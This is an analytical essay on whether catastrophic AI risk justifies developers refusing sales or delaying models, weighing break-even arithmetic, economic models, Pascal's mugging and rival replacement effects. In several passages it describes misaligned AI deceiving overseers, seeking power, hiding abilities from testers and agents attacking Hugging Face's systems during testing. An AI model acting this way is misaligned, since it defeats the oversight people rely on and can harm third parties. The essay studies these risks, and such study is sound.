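# Catastrophic AI risk as a reason to put security before commercial and diplomatic interests

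## The developers, the risks they name and the costs at issue

Frontier developers are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. In the United States they include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Several of their leaders hold that such models carry a catastrophic risk, meaning a chance of mass death, lasting loss of human control, the collapse of vital systems or harm on a similar scale. These companies also depend on selling the models. A developer can therefore earn money or goodwill by selling, releasing or sharing something that it thinks adds to a small chance of catastrophe. For example, a foreign customer may want access to a new model when the developer's own staff think the sale would make a disaster slightly more likely. The developer then has to decide whether to refuse,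 even though the customer may well buy from a rival.

One view is that the risk of catastrophe should lead AI developers to put security first, because revenue, reputation and good relations with governments matter little compared with harm on that scale. To judge this view, readers need to know something about what developers fear and what they would be giving up.

### The risks

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that is doing something they do not want. It usually starts from misalignment. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, defines misalignment in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) as a model pursuing an objective in ways that violate human intent or established boundaries. A model can meet this definition without being conscious or malicious. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside describe several ways misalignment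 could grow dangerous in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). A system might push a flawed objective to an extreme, or its goals might drift as its surroundings change. It might also seek power because power helps with many goals, or deceive its overseers into thinking they are still in charge.

The worry grew in 2026 because AI now does part of the work of building the next AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that this is starting to happen across the industry. Lehane writes that the fully autonomous version is not happening today. Both can be right, since human researchers still do much of the work. In July 2026, during testing, OpenAI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Indian Express reports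 that OpenAI later called the episode a "warning shot".

A criminal or a hostile government can use a capable model to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems faster than defenders repair them. Amodei wrote in June that frontier models already posed "very real risks" of this kind to financial systems, critical infrastructure and national security, according to The Free Press Journal's *Biological Risks May Soon Follow*. By September he was also worried about attacks that nobody had ordered. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The forecast covers March to September 2027, so it is still untested.

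Biological weapons offer the clearest path to mass death. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens. They argue that the chance of an engineered pandemic rises in proportion to that number, so an AI assistant that gave many more people the skill would multiply the danger. The argument is weakest in assuming that advice would make people able to create a pathogen, because laboratory work also takes materials and practice. Lehane's support for a California bill that would make sellers of synthetic genes follow screening standards fits this objection, because the bill would restrict access to materials, adding to any limits on help from AI models.

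The remaining fear is that an AI system will seize power, which would be the most extreme loss of control, or that people will use AI to take power and keep it. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*, a summary of a January 2026 essay, lists repression by autocratic states alongside bioweapons made by individuals. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how censorship and mass surveillance could make a concentration of power irreversible.

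This second version is much of the reason for refusing particular countries as customers. It is also the most political of the fears, because it depends on judging whom to trust, and the developer making that judgment could itself end up with too much power. The Indian Express reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supports careful pacing but has warned against concentrating oversight in a handful of companies. Developers' official lists of risks do not always include state repression. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers four domains: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a joint category for misalignment and AI that speeds up AI research. It has no separate domain for seizure of power by a government.

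### What developers have said, in 2023 and in 2026

The best-known public statement of these fears is a single sentence from May 30, 2023. It reads in part, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and ranks the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei, while leaders from Meta had not signed. The statement gives no probability or date for extinction, and it did not commit anyone to giving anything up. It is now mainly of historical interest because some signatories have since become much more specific.

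In September 2026 a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI, his earlier employer, of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, recounts the exchange and reports that within days Altman, Hassabis and Musk had endorsed Amodei's call for pacing, which means slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up. Mok does not dismiss their sincerity, but points out that such percentages are personal estimates over somewhat arbitrary periods, and that the people offering them have a great deal of money and political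 influence at stake in the debate.

OpenAI and Anthropic both restated their positions on November 30. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that human control is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that halting AI development is infeasible and undesirable. He thinks developers can make the risks "very small" with the right choices, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

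Amodei's "very small" can be reconciled with the 10% given by Hubinger, who also works for Anthropic. Hubinger was estimating what will happen, while Amodei was describing what could happen if companies and governments choose well. An estimate like Hubinger's is therefore a better guide to how dangerous Anthropic thinks its work is than Amodei's statement, which describes what the company hopes to achieve.

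Other executives are less alarmed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposes an industry-wide slowdown and argues that companies already have strong incentives to make their systems safe. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes AI chips, thinks a developer should slow down if its own systems are becoming uncontrollable, but that predictions of an AI apocalypse have little basis in science. Both men still signed a White House accord at the end of September, together with Musk, Amodei, Brockman and Google's Sundar Pichai. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, it includes internal controls on models, an independent auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the process.

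### Safety, security and what there is to protect

In this debate, safety means that a system does what its makers intend, and security means that other people cannot steal or misuse it. Safety researchers study how a model behaves and change how they train it, while security staff control who can access the computers and who can use the product.

Much of the security work concerns model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on their own machines, out of the developer's sight, and can often retrain it to stop refusing requests. The developer cannot cut off this access as it could by closing a customer's account.

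A rival can also gain from a model without stealing anything. In distillation, a company trains one model on the outputs of another, which transfers part of the second model's ability to the first. Securing the servers does not prevent this, because customers pay for the outputs. The developer has to monitor its customers or turn some of them away, which costs it sales.

Export controls work at an earlier stage. They are government limits on selling technology abroad, here mainly AI chips and the machines that make them. They are meant to reduce the computing power a rival country has for training its own models. A chip maker has no choice about the sales it loses to export controls, but a developer that refuses a legal sale has to justify that choice to its investors and the customer.

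Developers publish many of their own rules in safety frameworks, which specify the safeguards that different capabilities require. Google's framework works in a typical way. For each domain, Google's staff work out how a model could contribute to severe harm, then define the smallest set of abilities the model would need to do so, which they call a critical capability level. They test new models for signs of approaching such a level, and set an alert threshold below it to leave a margin. If a model reaches the level, Google judges whether its safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable. These safeguards either protect the model's weights or, like safety training and monitoring, govern the model in use.

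The two kinds of safeguard apply at different times. For misuse, Google requires safeguards on use only when it offers the model to outsiders, but it also considers how well the weights are protected when deciding whether to continue development, since a thief can take an unreleased model. These documents have also begun to overlap with the law. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices line up with a California statute and the European Union's code of practice. Even so, Lehane concedes that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing frontier risks.

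The debate over what developers should sacrifice covers both safety and security because a failure of either can produce the same disaster. An obedient model is dangerous if stolen, and a model that nobody has stolen can still attack outsiders, as happened at Hugging Face. A security measure, in the broad sense needed here, is therefore any step, including refusing a sale or delaying a model, meant to keep people from stealing or misusing dangerous capabilities or to keep those capabilities from escaping control.

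### What restraint costs

The commercial cost of putting security first can be lost sales or late products. Anthropic has postponed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, for its next system by at least six weeks. Amodei wrote that the delay was "to improve its security and alignment", in a post that Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reproduces. If the release is also delayed, rivals will have those weeks to sell against an older product.

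Outsiders can hardly estimate what the six-week delay cost Anthropic. According to *Anthropic* (2026), a report in the Greek financial newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, the company repeatedly warned investors before its November listing on Nasdaq that it would have to balance safety against commercial interests. Its shares rose 5% on the day Amodei announced the delay, which suggests that investors did not regard it as ruinous, although one day's trading after a volatile first week is thin evidence. Amodei also writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, but the company has reasons to give a generous account of its own sacrifices.

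Warning of catastrophic risk can damage a developer's reputation. David Sacks, formerly President Donald Trump's adviser on AI, said in April that Anthropic was good at two things, product releases and "scaring people", and he has accused it of using fear to obtain regulation that suits it. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, called one strain of AI safety thinking "Marxism-Leninism for the algorithmic age". Such critics can point to OpenAI's decision in 2019 to hold back the largest version of its language model GPT-2 over fears of misuse. OpenAI released it about nine months later and said that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse" in the meantime. The Indian Express, which recounts all this, adds that current systems are far more capable than GPT-2. Even so, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic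 for Amodei's latest proposals.

A developer can also lose standing by appearing hostile to other countries. The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agrees with Amodei about export controls but objects to his "aggressively adversarial framing". A developer that tries to sound moderate faces the opposite criticism. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told The Indian Express that what AI companies are doing "could kill us all" and called for an indefinite international moratorium. Caution can also help a developer recruit. Amodei says that many recruits joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice, and that rivals took more interest in the practice once they heard why they had lost the candidate. The effect of a security measure on a developer's reputation therefore depends heavily on whose opinion the developer needs, and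 some measures may improve it.

Diplomatic costs arise when a measure causes friction with a foreign government or the developer's own. Trump has called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax" and suggested that slowing the American industry would benefit China. An American developer that argues for slowing down therefore contradicts its own president, although he later signed the September accord. A developer may also want to hold back a foreign government whose cooperation it seeks. Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls on China and to seek an agreement with China on AI safety. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, he also wants democracies to keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible". Beijing has reason to resent the controls, and its resentment could hinder the safety talks, including the work of a new hotline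 between the two countries for reporting AI incidents. The developer that lobbied for the controls would then suffer only part of the harm, and the rest would fall on people in both countries who had no say in the decision.

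## The argument from catastrophic stakes, premise by premise

A developer that refuses a sale or delays a model pays a definite price for a benefit it may never see. The argument that it should pay anyway has five premises:

1. The possible loss is enormous.
2. The security measure lowers the probability of that loss.
3. The cost of the measure is bounded.
4. No cheaper or better measure is available.
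5. The developer is entitled to decide.

The argument works only if all five premises hold. The premise that the measure lowers the risk fails if rivals would supply whatever the developer withheld, and no more safely. The premise that the developer is entitled to decide fails if the decision belongs to a government or to the people at risk. Both depend on particular cases and on politics. Simple arithmetic helps a great deal in testing the other three.

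### The break-even rule

A measure is worth taking when the fall in the probability of catastrophe, multiplied by the loss, exceeds the cost:

fall in probability × loss > cost

Suppose a measure costs a developer $500 million and the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive. If each life is worth $1 million, the loss is $8,000 trillion. The measure is then worth its cost if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 1 in 16 million, which is the cost divided by the loss.

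Governments routinely put a monetary value on saving lives. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, explain how American agencies do it. The agencies estimate how much people will pay to reduce their risk of dying by a small amount, often about 1 in 10,000, either by asking them or by looking at how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million. A value of $1 million is therefore cautious, even though most of the world's people are much poorer than Americans. At $10 million a life, the break-even point would be 1 in 160 million.

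As shareholders, the company's owners can lose at most what the company is worth, however many people die. If it is worth $1 trillion, lowering the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 16 million is worth only $62,500 to them. A manager who cared only about the share price would not spend $500 million on a measure unless it lowered the risk by at least 1 in 2,000. A $500 million measure that lowers the risk by less than that, but by more than 1 in 16 million, benefits the world but loses shareholders money.

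Mark Zuckerberg is right that companies already have strong incentives to make their systems safe. Shareholders and managers don't want to die, and smaller accidents can drive customers away. But his point is limited, because most of the loss in a catastrophe would fall on people who own no part of the company. Economists call such a loss an externality. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) writes that the externalities from AI laboratories are clearly "huge", and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research.

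The rule can also count against refusing a sale. If the refusal sent the customer to a less careful supplier and raised the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 16 million, it would do $500 million of expected harm, on top of the $500 million in lost revenue. Nobody can measure a change that small, or even tell from the numbers whether it is a rise or a fall. High stakes make the decision important without showing which option is safer. The developer has to establish that separately, for example with evidence about how the customer would use the model and what it would buy instead.

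### The size of the loss

The premise that the loss is enormous is the strongest of the five. If the catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, the break-even point would still be only 1 in 1.6 million. Many people would also consider extinction worse than the sum of 8 billion deaths. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same, but he acknowledges that many people instinctively feel otherwise. Counting future generations would make the loss far larger. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, cites a conservative estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that 10 million billion people could yet live on Earth. On that estimate, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 10 billion lives, compared with 8,000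 if only people now alive count.

Numbers like these are open to an objection called Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to come back tomorrow with an astronomical reward. You are almost sure he is lying, but he can always name a reward large enough to make up for your doubt. If you choose by multiplying probabilities by payoffs, you have to hand over the wallet. Philosophers call it fanaticism to let tiny chances of vast outcomes dominate every choice. A developer that reasoned like this could justify any sacrifice by pointing to extinction, and anyone who wanted something from the developer could use the same argument to get it.

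Häggström doesn't think anyone has solved this problem. He says that 8,000 expected deaths deserve very serious weight, but he won't call a one-in-a-million risk impermissible because of that multiplication alone. The online essay *Most small probabilities aren’t pascalian* defends acting on such risks because people routinely prevent, mitigate or insure against them. It concludes that nobody needs to worry about Pascal's mugging at probabilities of one in a million or higher.

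That defence covers the danger as developers describe it, since Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is far too high to be Pascalian. The defence works less well for the change that a single measure makes, because a fall of 1 in 16 million is well below one in a million. One could reply that a small contribution to reducing a large risk is different from a stranger's wild promise. A single vote rarely decides an election, yet few people regard voting as a case of Pascal's mugging. Still, a developer would have a stronger case if it could argue that its $500 million measure lowers the risk by at least one in a million. The expected benefit would then be at least $8 billion, so the case would no longer depend on a very precise estimate of the reduction in risk.

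### The limit on the cost

When a developer refuses a contract, its loss is limited to the revenue and perhaps some goodwill, but the losses add up if it accepts every such trade. Lowering the risk by one percentage point would take 160,000 measures that each lower it by 1 in 16 million. At $500 million each, they would cost $80 trillion, which no company could pay. A developer can afford only a few large sacrifices, so it needs to find the ones that do far better than break even.

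The argument also sets no limit on sacrifices if future generations count for enough. Shulman and Thornley call this overshooting. If it would be an overwhelming loss for future people never to exist, a government should impose extreme burdens on the living for tiny reductions in risk. For instance, it might pay researchers large salaries not to work on risky technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents never meet anyone else, and cut Social Security and medical care to fund this. Shulman and Thornley think no democratic government could sustain such a policy, and they rest their own case on the lives of people today. A developer can do the same and lose little, since 8 billion lives are enough to justify large sacrifices.

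AI might save lives, so delaying it could do harm that revenue figures don't measure. Jones's 2023 paper is the clearest attempt to weigh this. In his simpler model, society decides how long to run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He describes his risk figures as "completely made up" and uses them to show how the trade-off works. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. That ratio rises as people get richer. Society should stop running the AI when the ratio reaches 10, which is the growth rate divided by the annual risk.

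The stopping point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Under log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. Society then runs the AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer and accepts a 1 in 3 chance of extinction. Economists often assume that the value of extra consumption falls faster, with a risk aversion of 2 or more. At 2, society stops after four and a half years, 57% richer, having accepted a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should never start, even under log utility.

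Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk when society adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| Risk aversion | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (close to log utility) | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
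| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The 93.4% figure is another case of fanaticism, here in favour of building AI. Under strict log utility, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction, a result that Jones finds unappealing. With a risk aversion of 2 or 3, wellbeing has a ceiling, so even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because deaths from disease and deaths from extinction are measured in the same unit.

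This makes delay look very harmful. Halving a death rate of 1% would save about 40 million of the world's 8 billion people each year. Putting that off by six weeks, the length of Anthropic's delay to pretraining, would mean about 4.6 million more deaths. To offset those deaths, the delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 1 in 1,700, roughly 9,000 times the reduction needed to offset a $500 million cost.

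The 1 in 1,700 figure is almost certainly too demanding. It assumes that the medical benefits would arrive in full on day one and that one developer's pause would delay all of them. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that "weak links", the tasks that AI cannot yet do, will delay the large gains but may speed up the dangers, since damage to a single link can do great harm. His earlier table compares adopting AI now with never adopting it, but a pause gives up much less, because most of the benefits are still available when it ends. Jones notes that waiting may be best while safety work is still lowering the risk. The economic essay *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds such a pause to Jones's framework, along with growth that doesn't come from advanced AI, and finds that such growth weakens the case for accepting high risks. Even so,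 a long delay by the whole industry could lead to many deaths, and a developer that argues for such a delay has to account for them.

### Cheaper and better measures

A measure can pass the break-even rule and still be a waste of money. If $50 million of customer monitoring lowers the risk by as much as refusing a $500 million sale, the developer should monitor the customer. Refusing the sale as well would then achieve less, because the monitoring has already removed part of the danger. The developer could also make the sale and spend the proceeds on safety research. Advocates of cooperation argue that agreements with rivals might do better than any of these.

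Governments, at least, seem to have plenty of good options left. Shulman and Thornley priced a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters at under $400 billion over a decade, of which AI safety and governance might take up to $10 billion. They judge that the package would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points, saving 181,500 American lives in expectation. Even at $7 million a life, and with a steep discount because the benefits come later, those lives are worth $646 billion, which exceeds the package's cost without counting anyone outside the United States.

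Jones's 2025 paper takes it for granted that AI will be built and asks how much society should spend on making it safer. His main case has these assumptions:

- There is a 1% chance of extinction, which arrives once, in ten years.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending a whole year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove half of the removable part.
- A life is worth $10 million, and future generations count for nothing.

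The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The figure is so high because a 1% chance of losing a life worth $10 million amounts to $100,000 per person, more than the average American produces in a year. For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality rate was around 0.3%. Giving some weight to as many future people as are alive now raises the best spending level to 29.5% of GDP.

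He then ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. For example, the risk varied between zero and 2%, and the share that spending could remove varied from none to all of it. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the runs it was zero, mostly when the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. It also falls to zero if spending is one-fifth as effective as in the main case, even though the possible loss is just as large. Jones's results therefore support heavy spending on measures that work, but they give a developer no reason to make a sacrifice whose effect it cannot explain. They also concern a society that both pays for the measures and benefits from them, which is not the position of a single company.

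Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, questioned what the money would buy. His slides, *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* (Lashkari 2023), respond to the 2025 paper despite their earlier date. He observes that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect AI development itself. Delaying an AI model, for example, counts as a safety measure in Jones's spending model and as a loss of growth, and perhaps of lives, in his earlier model. Neither model alone accounts for all the benefits and losses of a delay.

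Lashkari also doubts the probabilities, and this objection is strong. No AI catastrophe on this scale has happened, so nobody can estimate the probability from past frequency. Economists rely on expert opinion instead. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Lashkari lists several biases that could distort such answers, including overconfidence and framing effects. Shulman and Thornley concede that researchers in an earlier survey gave implausibly different answers when the questions were slightly reworded.

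They reply that the estimates don't have to be accurate, as long as the true risk is above some low value. That is a reasonable defence of an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, but a much weaker defence of an estimate of how much a measure would reduce it. To support their figure of 0.1 percentage points, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds consistent with what we know, and say it is plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. That may well be right, but it is a judgment, and a developer that refuses a sale is relying on the same kind of judgment.

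Lashkari suggests that society might prefer to guard against the worst probabilities it finds credible. This approach usually favours caution, but it gives no clear answer when the cautious step might itself raise the risk, because the worst credible case then counts against that step too. Häggström would require developers to show convincingly that the risk is small before they deploy a model.

### The atmospheric ignition case

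People have had to make a decision like this at least once before. While building the first atomic bombs, physicists in the Manhattan Project worried that the heat of an explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and that the fusion might sustain itself and burn the whole atmosphere. Three of them found that hot air would lose energy through radiation faster than fusion could supply it, even on assumptions that exaggerated the danger. They still ended their report by calling further work on the subject "highly desirable".

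Häggström takes this as evidence that the people in charge went ahead with the first nuclear test, in July 1945, without being certain that the world would survive it. The report is weaker evidence than he suggests, because it dates from 1946 and so its last sentence cannot show how confident the physicists were on the day of the test.

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck recalled a conversation in which Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, apparently set the limit of acceptable risk at three in a million. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* calls this the only documented attempt to decide on such a limit. With today's population, it would mean 24,000 expected deaths. But the number is doubtful. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives it as one in three million, and reports that the physicist Hans Bethe said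 Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was no chance of ignition at all. CSER's *Meet the people out to stop humanity from destroying itself* quotes a stricter condition from Compton, that nobody should ever make the bombs without a "firm and reliable conclusion" that they could not explode the air or the sea.

If Compton said anything of the kind, he was willing to give up a decisive weapon in the middle of a world war to avoid a very small chance of extinction. That is the argument from catastrophic stakes in its purest form, and it doesn't look like a Pascal's mugging. He never had to give up the weapon, because a few physicists could take the much easier step of calculating the risk from well-understood laws, and the result was reassuring.

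AI developers have no such calculation. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it concluded in its technical report that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and added that the risk needed further research. Häggström compares this to the ending of the ignition report. He also doubts that testing can settle the matter, because testers can't cover every situation a model will meet, a capable model might hide its abilities, and a dangerously persuasive one could manipulate the testers. If he is right, an AI developer can argue more easily than Compton could that no measure less burdensome than restraint is enough.

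Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* reports that Compton and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the project's scientific director, felt they had to press ahead because Germany might be building a bomb, and tried to quantify the risk of ignition while they worked.

### Why build the systems at all

AI developers give a similar reason for continuing, and they need one because the break-even rule applies to closing a company as well as to refusing sales. Closing a $1 trillion company would be worth the cost if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 8,000. If the overall danger is 10%, as Hubinger's estimate implies, the company would only have to be responsible for 1/800 of it. It seems that someone confident enough in the premises to give up $500 million should also be willing to give up the whole business.

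Häggström reaches this conclusion by another route. He compares an AI developer to a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge to save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Unlike the developer, the driver asks the passengers first. Häggström judges the present risk from AI to be well into double-digit percentages and considers the leading companies' work morally impermissible. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is more tolerant of risk. He uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction a person would accept for the sake of AI, and puts his own at 2%. Häggström warns that this limit cannot apply separately to each new model. If each release carried a 2% risk, humanity would be more likely extinct than alive after 35 of them.

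Closing the company would also mean giving up whatever good its AI would do, which could change the answer. Häggström reports that in 2023 Dario Amodei put the risk of catastrophe at 10 to 25%. In Jones's second model, with a risk aversion of 2, faster growth alone would justify a risk of at most 4.9%, while faster growth combined with a halved death rate would justify up to 29%. To justify the risk he estimates, a developer who agrees with Amodei therefore has to expect extraordinary medical progress from AI, and must also explain why the world can't wait for that progress until the risk is lower.

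The developers' usual explanation is that the world won't wait. Häggström identifies two versions of this argument, that somebody else will build the technology anyway and that humanity will be better off if one's own company builds it first. Amodei's view that halting AI development is infeasible is an argument of the same kind. The explanation is a serious one, because if several companies can build much the same systems, the departure of a careful one would make development less careful overall without reducing the danger much.

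But the argument that rivals would replace a developer that left the field has a weakness, because it applies just as well to smaller sacrifices. If rivals would soon make up for the loss of an entire company, they would presumably also make up for a refused sale or a six-week delay, and the developer would have no reason to accept either. If they would not make up for the sale, they might not fully replace the company either, in which case leaving the field would lower the risk. To defend both building AI and making sacrifices for security, a developer has to believe that rivals can replace the company but not the particular thing it is holding back.

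Both can be true at once. For example, other companies could carry on frontier research without Anthropic while none could match its newest model for a few months. But the developer needs evidence of this for each measure, and it has a financial interest in finding that its departure would be useless. The industry's history is another reason for doubt. By Häggström's account, Google DeepMind began as a project to build superintelligence for everyone's benefit, OpenAI's founders acted partly out of distrust of DeepMind, and Anthropic and xAI grew out of distrust of OpenAI. Each new company added a competitor, which made it easier for the next one to say that somebody else would build the technology anyway.

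## Whether one developer's sacrifice lowers the risk

Refusing a sale or delaying a model can change the risk of catastrophe in several ways at once. The developer stops adding some danger, although rivals may supply part of it instead. Other companies may follow its example. The developer may also fall behind, which leaves it with less influence over the industry and over governments. Put together:

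fall in risk = danger withheld − danger that rivals supply instead + effect of the example − effect of lost influence

A sacrifice can therefore do much more good than its direct effect suggests, or it can do harm.

### What rivals supply instead

The replacement effect is the share of a refused sale or delayed model that rivals supply instead. Suppose a sale would bring in $500 million and raise the chance of catastrophe by one in a million, which means 8,000 expected deaths. If the replacement effect is 90%, rivals would still cause 7,200 of those expected deaths, and refusing the sale would prevent only 800. At $1 million a life, that is worth $800 million, somewhat more than the $500 million given up. If the replacement effect is 20%, refusing would prevent 6,400 expected deaths, worth $6.4 billion.

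These figures hold only if rivals are as careful as the developer. With 90% replacement, the refusal raises the risk if the rivals' sales are more than about 11% more dangerous than the developer's own would have been. With 20% replacement, the rivals' sales would have to be more than five times as dangerous. Lost influence also matters more when replacement is high, because even a small loss could cancel out a direct benefit of 1 in 10 million.

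Nobody has measured a replacement effect for AI, but some cases are clearly closer to 90% and others to 20%. A developer that turns away a customer when several rivals sell a similar model is close to 90%. Anthropic's strict blocks on biology questions may be another such case. In *I take responsibility*, Constantin (2026) reports Amodei saying that biologists joke about the blocks and that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point. If another company's model lacks similar blocks, a biologist with a harmless question can easily switch to it, and so can a would-be bioterrorist. Amodei also says that Anthropic has blocked possible attempts to use its models for bioweapons, though how much good that did depends on where those users went next.

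The replacement effect is closer to 20% when nobody else has the ability in question. If Amodei is right that Anthropic was several months ahead, nobody else could match its Mythos models when it kept them from general release between February and June 2026. By October, Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting weaknesses in software. Withholding the same ability would therefore have achieved a lot in the spring but much less in the autumn. A delay of a few months can still be valuable if defenders use it well. Anthropic gave early access to a small group of partners working on cyber defence, who could look for weaknesses before most attackers had a comparable tool.

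Protecting model weights probably has a low replacement effect too, because a thief who fails to steal the best model has to use a weaker one that is free to download or try to steal from another company that also guards its weights.

### The race to the top

Amodei thinks a developer can change what its rivals do. In his November essay, he calls this the "race to the top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is workable and something like market pressure pushes the others to adopt it. His main example is recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, which he says works "almost without fail". He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Rivals can also use the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and the public can use its analyses of risk to judge the industry.

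According to Amodei, this works best for the leading company, but also to some extent for others. That is plausible, because if a struggling company adopts a costly practice, its rivals can blame the practice for the struggle, which is harder when the company is ahead of them.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting story but notes that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices, so rivals may overestimate how much those practices matter to recruits. For Amodei's purposes this hardly matters, as long as the rivals act on it. But Amodei is describing the success of his own strategy, and evidence from people who don't work for him would be better.

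Safety frameworks are the usual example. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published their own frameworks. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is very critical of Anthropic but accepts that it got both companies to write their frameworks, and that the idea then became part of state laws in California and New York. The online essay *Two Anthropics* suggests instead that large laboratories may have developed similar documents in parallel because they faced similar regulatory pressure. The similarity between the frameworks can't show which explanation is right, because both predict it.

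Embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-level access who check a developer's safety practices, are a better test. On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay at 10 a.m. committing Anthropic to them, and by Mok's timeline Altman endorsed pacing two and a half hours later. Outlook India reports that Altman also said OpenAI would adopt independent evaluators with employee-level access. It seems unlikely that OpenAI arrived at such a specific promise independently on the same day. But Mok remarks that the executives' messages almost seemed coordinated, and if they were, the companies were acting on an agreement rather than following an example. The practice also falls short of the promise. Mowshowitz writes that the laboratories are letting evaluators in without giving them an employee's full access, partly because they have intellectual property to protect.

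In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long critique, the pseudonymous writer CA23 (2026) calls the strategy deeply flawed but says that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, and that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. These points add some further support because a critic has little reason to exaggerate them, though they are still one person's judgment.

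But companies can also copy each other's carelessness. In 2025 OpenAI updated its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026). In February 2026 Anthropic removed its promise to pause, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* (2026).

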